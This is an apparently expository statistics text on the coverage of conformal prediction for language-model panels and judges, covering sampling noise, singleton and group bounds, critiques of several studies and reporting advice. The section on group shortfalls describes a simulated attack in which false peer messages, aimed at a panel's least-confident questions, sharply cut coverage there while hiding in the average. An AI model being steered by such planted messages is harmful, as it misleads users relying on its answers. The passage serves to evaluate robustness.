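*Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that if the scores are continuous and the items independent, coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as in the rank proof. This is because, for each calibration score, we can take the probability that a new score falls below it. These n probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the threshold's coverage is the k-th smallest of them. The mean coverage is k/(n+1), and the standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/n).

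At α = 0.10, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration items and 1 point with 1,000. With 100 items, roughly one calibration set in 18 gives a threshold that covers less than 85% of new items. A user who wants 90% coverage from their particular calibration set, not just on average across sets, can use a slightly higher score as the threshold. With 1,000 items, using about the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage for about 95% of calibration sets.

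A study can't observe the true coverage of a threshold. It estimates it from m test items, which adds noise of its own:

standard deviation of measured coverage ≈ √( α(1−α) · (1/n + 1/m) )

| Calibration items | 90% target: calibration draw alone | With an equally large test set | 95% target: calibration draw alone | With an equally large test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
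| 400 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A huge test set doesn't make up for a small calibration set. It measures the coverage of one threshold precisely, but a different sample of 100 calibration items would have given a different threshold. At α = 0.10, a coverage shortfall of two percentage points reaches two standard deviations only when the calibration and test sets each have about 1,800 items. If ten questions share each document, the effective sample size can be closer to the number of documents than the number of questions.

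Marques F. (2023) derived the exact distribution of measured coverage, a result that requires only continuous scores and exchangeable items. Counting the scores above the threshold gives nearly the same answer. A known number of calibration scores lie above it, and the test items that score above it are the misses. If the calibration and test halves are exchangeable and equally large, which half each of these high scores falls in is about as random as a fair coin toss.

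### Published figures against chance

The lowest coverage that Wang and colleagues report for their main panel at the 95% target is 93.0%, in psychology, with 399 calibration items and 399 test items. This is 1.3 standard deviations below the target. Nineteen calibration scores were above the threshold, and 28 test items were missed. If the scores are exchangeable, 28 or more misses happen about one time in nine.

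Their LogiQA coverage is 88.6% against a target of 90%. This shortfall is smaller, but with 4,339 items on each side of the split, the standard deviation is only 0.64 points, so the result is 2.2 standard deviations below the target. A shortfall at least that large has a probability of about 1 in 60. However, this is one of 80 coverage figures for that panel (ten datasets, four rounds, two targets), and among 80 independent figures, one or two would be expected to fall that low by chance. The four rounds share a split, so the figures aren't independent, but the LogiQA shortfall is still weak evidence of a problem.

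The physics result for the second panel is harder to attribute to chance. Coverage in the last round was 90.5%, against a target of 95%. By the formula, this is 3.7 standard deviations low, which suggests a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The actual probability is higher because the distribution has a longer tail on the low side when α is small. In this case, 31 calibration scores were above the threshold and 62 test items were missed, and the probability of a split that uneven is about 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by the panel's 50 figures gives a probability of at most about 3% that at least one would be this uneven by chance. Chance remains possible, but something else may have differed between the calibration and test halves.

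Hu and Su found that coverage fell to 73.9% when models received false peer messages, a drop too large to be chance. Even if the four models' answers to each of the 300 questions in the first run count as one observation, leaving 150 for calibration and 150 for testing, the standard deviation is 3.5 points, and the drop is more than four times that. An unusually hard test set can't explain the drop either, because coverage was 90% on the same questions without the messages.

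Coverage figures also make differences in the miss rate look small. The second panel covered 90.5% of physics questions against a target of 95%, but its miss rate of 9.5% was nearly twice the 5% the user had allowed.

### Averages over many splits

Coverage averaged over many random splits of one dataset must be close to the target, because shuffling makes the items exchangeable whatever the dataset contains. More splits bring the average closer to k/(n+1) but add no information about coverage on new questions.

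This is why Hu and Su's coverage without peer messages, averaged over 2,000 splits, came to 90.0% or 90.1% in each of three runs.

The spread between splits is more informative for a user because it shows how much coverage might vary with a single calibration set. For Wang and colleagues' eight exam subjects, the formula predicts standard deviations of 1.2–1.5 points at the 95% target and 1.6–2.1 at the 90% target. Over 20 splits, they measured 1.0–1.7 and 1.1–2.4 points, respectively. A standard deviation estimated from 20 splits is uncertain by about a sixth, so the measurements agree well with the formula.

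Mistaking the standard error of an average over splits for the standard deviation of a single split makes a result look far too certain. With 400 calibration items, 400 test items and a 90% target, one split has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the average of 100 splits has a standard error of only 0.2. If a study reports "90.0 ± 0.2", the 0.2 is the precision of its average, and a user with one calibration set should still expect coverage to be off by about two points.

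### Errors among singletons

A system that acts on singletons needs to know how often they are wrong, and miscoverage answers this only loosely. Every wrong singleton is a miss, so wrong singletons make up at most a share α of all items. If a share r of all sets are singletons, their error rate is therefore at most

α / r.

At α = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate among singletons is 5% when every set is a singleton, 10% when half are, and 83% when 6% are. When 5% or fewer are singletons, the bound allows every singleton to be wrong. The bound is most useful for panels that rarely escalate.

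Law is the extreme case in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In the first round, 1.5% of the law sets were singletons, so the certificate does not bound the singletons' accuracy. All of them, about eight, were correct, but that small a sample is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

The published singleton accuracies come from a different rule, which stops the debate at the first singleton. By the end, this rule had produced singletons on 6.2% of law questions. Dividing α by 6.2% doesn't give a valid bound on their error rate, because the certificate doesn't cover debates that stop early. The 20% allowance does cover all four rounds, but it is again too large to give a useful bound because it exceeds 6.2%.

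For law, Wang and colleagues report 90.0% accuracy on questions that reached a singleton before the final round, compared with 67.9% for stopping as soon as the agents agree. The 90.0% is 27 correct answers out of about 30, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 73% to 98%. The 67.9% covers most of the subject's 551 questions. The 22-point difference is therefore between an easy selection and nearly the whole exam, and Wang and colleagues call it a selection effect. A fairer comparison would use the accuracy of unanimous answers on the same 30 questions.

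### Shortfalls in groups

The bound for singletons applies to any group. If a group makes up a share g of all items, marginal coverage permits miscoverage of up to α/g within that group.

No method can remove this problem entirely. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, start from the known result that, without assumptions about the data, a method can't guarantee coverage for each individual input unless its sets are uselessly large. They then consider the weaker guarantee of 1−α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. Calibrating everything at 1−αδ is enough, because even if all the misses fell into one such group, its miss rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. They prove that when inputs practically never repeat, no assumption-free method does substantially better.

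To get 90% coverage in every group with at least a tenth of the questions, a user would have to calibrate at 99%. When Wang and colleagues did so, the final prediction sets for law questions contained an average of 9.2 options, out of at most ten. The user can avoid the 99% level by naming a few groups beforehand and calibrating each one separately, as long as each has enough items.

An attack on one group of questions can also be hard to see in the average. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who doesn't know the correct answers and sends false peer messages only on the 10% of questions where the panel is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A user who checks 150 questions against a threshold set on another 150 would see overall coverage fall short by little more than one standard deviation.

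### Do minority-class shortfalls show failed exchangeability?

Some researchers treat below-target coverage in a group as proof that exchangeability has failed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha (2026) present CONFIDE, a method for small text classifiers such as BERT. Its nonconformity score compares an input's distance to training examples with the candidate label and its distance to examples with other labels. They found that coverage often fell below the target, especially in minority classes, and concluded that exchangeability often fails, particularly in datasets with class imbalance or drifting inputs.

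Class imbalance can't break exchangeability the way drift can. Random draws from a collection of 90 cats and 10 dogs are as exchangeable as draws from a balanced one. Evidence that exchangeability failed would have to come from overall coverage, or from class coverage when each class was calibrated separately. The reported results include examples of each kind, and they don't all mean the same thing.

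On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the smallest model's overall coverage was close to the target, but its coverage on questions whose correct answer was "false" was well below it. The model had answered "true" to 906 of these 1,237 questions. They make up about 38% of the 3,270 test questions, so at α = 0.10 the overall guarantee can hold with a miss rate of up to 26% on them. A biased model can therefore produce this shortfall even when the guarantee holds.

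On CoLA, where a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, overall coverage was too low. Coverage of the unacceptable sentences was zero at every α above 0.25. Since these make up about 31% of the 1,043 sentences in the public validation set, overall coverage can't have exceeded about 69%, while the target just above α = 0.25 is almost 75%. That shortfall is about three standard deviations with 1,000 calibration sentences, but little more than one with 100. Vellore and Jha don't state how many calibration sentences they used.

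If chance isn't the explanation, reused data is a better candidate than imbalance. Vellore and Jha searched over network layers, numbers of neighbours, distance measures and other settings, and tuned for both accuracy and coverage. The guarantee doesn't hold if they used calibration items in that search. Their reported accuracies also fit test sets the size of the full public validation sets, which suggests that the calibration items came from the training files. If the model had already been trained on those items, exchangeability would indeed have failed, but a user could fix this by calibrating on items not used in training.

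Calibrating each class separately narrowed the gap on BoolQ but didn't close it at small α. The rank proof holds for any model, however biased, so a remaining gap larger than chance would have to come from the data or the code, not from the remaining model bias that Vellore and Jha suggest.

On CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset, they report that coverage of the "neutral" class stayed below 50% at every α, despite separate calibration. Their formula contradicts this at small α. It gives each label a p-value of at least 1/(c+1), where c is the number of calibration items in the class, and keeps every label whose p-value is above α. For small enough α it keeps all labels, so coverage must be 100%, with or without exchangeability. Unless the plotted range leaves out such small values, the code or the plot must differ from the formula. The reported accuracies are also multiples of 1/56,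 which suggests a test set of 56 items, only a handful of them neutral.

Vellore and Jha's advice to check coverage for each class is still sound, because the overall figure alone would have hidden the problem on BoolQ.

### Coverage above the target

Coverage well above the target also needs an explanation. With continuous scores and exchangeable items, average coverage exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1), so an average of 96% at a 90% target departs from the theory as much as an average of 84% does.

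Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models rate 240 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used conformal prediction to build a set of ratings meant to contain the average human rating, rounded to a whole number. They tested each of the 16 combinations of judge and criterion at four values of α, and all 64 coverage figures were above the target. Gupta and Kumar present this as confirmation of the guarantee.

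At a 90% target, the 16 figures average 96.3%. With 120 items on each side and 20 splits, chance should move each figure by only about 0.9 points, so most of the excess must have another cause. The nonconformity score is the distance between the judge's rating and the human rating, and this distance can only be a whole number from 0 to 4. Ties therefore raise coverage in steps, as they do when a score only counts votes.

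The reported coverage changes in steps. For relevance, Llama-3.1-70B had 96.1% coverage whether the target was 90%, 85% or 80%. In 12 of the 16 combinations, coverage was identical at the 85% and 80% targets. When coverage stays the same while α changes, there may be ties between scores.

Set size shows how much information the user loses in exchange for the extra coverage. Mistral's fluency sets reached 100% coverage but contained an average of 4.99 of the five ratings, so they gave the user almost no information. For relevance, sets at the 90% target contained about three ratings, with coverage between 92.8% and 96.1%.

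Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of an individual set to flag difficult documents. Their score can't support this because each judge and criterion has a single threshold, so the size depends only on how close the judge's rating is to either end of the scale. With a threshold of 1, a rating of 3 gives {2, 3, 4} and a rating of 5 gives {4, 5}. At that threshold, their suggestion to trust sets of at most two ratings means trusting a judge whenever it gives the best or worst mark.

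The evidence for the proposal is a correlation of 0.58 between set size and the judge's actual error, pooled over all judges and criteria. Much of this correlation probably reflects differences between the criteria, because the calibration step makes sets larger wherever errors are larger. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Different judges tended to give large sets to the same summaries, but this may only mean that they agreed on which ones deserved an extreme rating.

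Ties may also affect panels whose agents state probabilities, because the stated values tend to be round numbers. On LogiQA, Wang and colleagues' final threshold at the 95% target was 0.977, which corresponds to a pooled probability of 2.3%, or a total of seven percentage points across three agents. Coverage was 96.2%, which is 2.6 standard deviations higher than expected. Chance could also explain this, because there were 80 figures to choose from.

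Coverage can also be high for two reasons unrelated to ties. The items in use may be easier than the calibration items, as in the cost forecasts of *Green SARC*. Or someone may have exposed the pipeline to the test answers, which lowers their scores and raises coverage. A user who is pleased with a figure above the target is unlikely to check for this exposure.

### An order of diagnosis

When a figure differs from its target, it saves work to go through the possible causes from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

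1. Chance. Compute the standard deviation from n, m and α, or count the high scores in each half when α is small. Allow for the number of figures in the study, and count documents instead of questions if questions share them.
2. Reused data. Find out which items anyone used to choose prompts, weights, scores, network layers or α. Then pool the stored scores, shuffle them and calibrate again many times. If the average is still well below the target, the code is wrong. If it returns to the target, the code is probably fine, and the original halves differed through bad luck, reuse or a change.
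3. A changed pipeline. Run a sample of the old calibration questions again and compare the correct answers' scores with the stored ones. Some movement is normal when models sample their words, so the comparison needs the whole distribution of scores. Logs can reveal time-outs or a new model version on one side only.
4. Changed questions. Compare subjects, lengths, sources and dates, and have experts label a fresh sample. If coverage returns to the target after reweighting by subject, the mix of questions is a plausible cause.
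5. A selected subgroup. Ask whether anyone defined the group before seeing the results, and compare its miss rate with α/g. The shortfall may be within the guarantee and still be unacceptable to the people in that group.

The last step catches the common mistake of defining a group by the same score that decides coverage. Hu and Su sorted questions by the correct answer's probability, and the lowest tenth had low coverage even without false messages, because the threshold excludes the roughly one-tenth of correct answers with the lowest probability. Measuring coverage only on questions that the panel answered wrongly causes the same problem. Groups based on the subject, the source or the panel's stated confidence avoid it, because a user can form them without the answer key.

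### What a report should state

To make these checks, a reader most needs n and m for each coverage figure, because without them nobody can tell a two-point shortfall from noise. The report should also include the number of random splits and specify whether "±" means the spread between splits or the standard error of their average.

A report should give set sizes alongside coverage, preferably as the shares of empty sets, singletons and sets that contain every option. The average size alone can mislead because empty sets lower it. Vellore and Jha's measure of compactness counts only sets that contain the correct answer, so it has to be read together with coverage. For singletons, the report should give the number of correct and wrong answers and name the rule used to choose the round. If a score has few possible values, the report should list them and describe how the method treats ties.

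The report should include coverage for each group, the number of items in each group, and who chose the groups and when. It should also state where the calibration and test items came from, including whether they share documents and whether any were used in training or tuning.

Dates and exact model versions matter most once the system is in use. A certificate describes one pipeline during one period, and a product name such as "Claude Haiku 4.5" doesn't specify the prompts, sampling settings or later changes by the provider. If the report gives the dates of the calibration runs and includes the questions and scores, a later user can rerun the questions and check whether the pipeline still behaves as it did.
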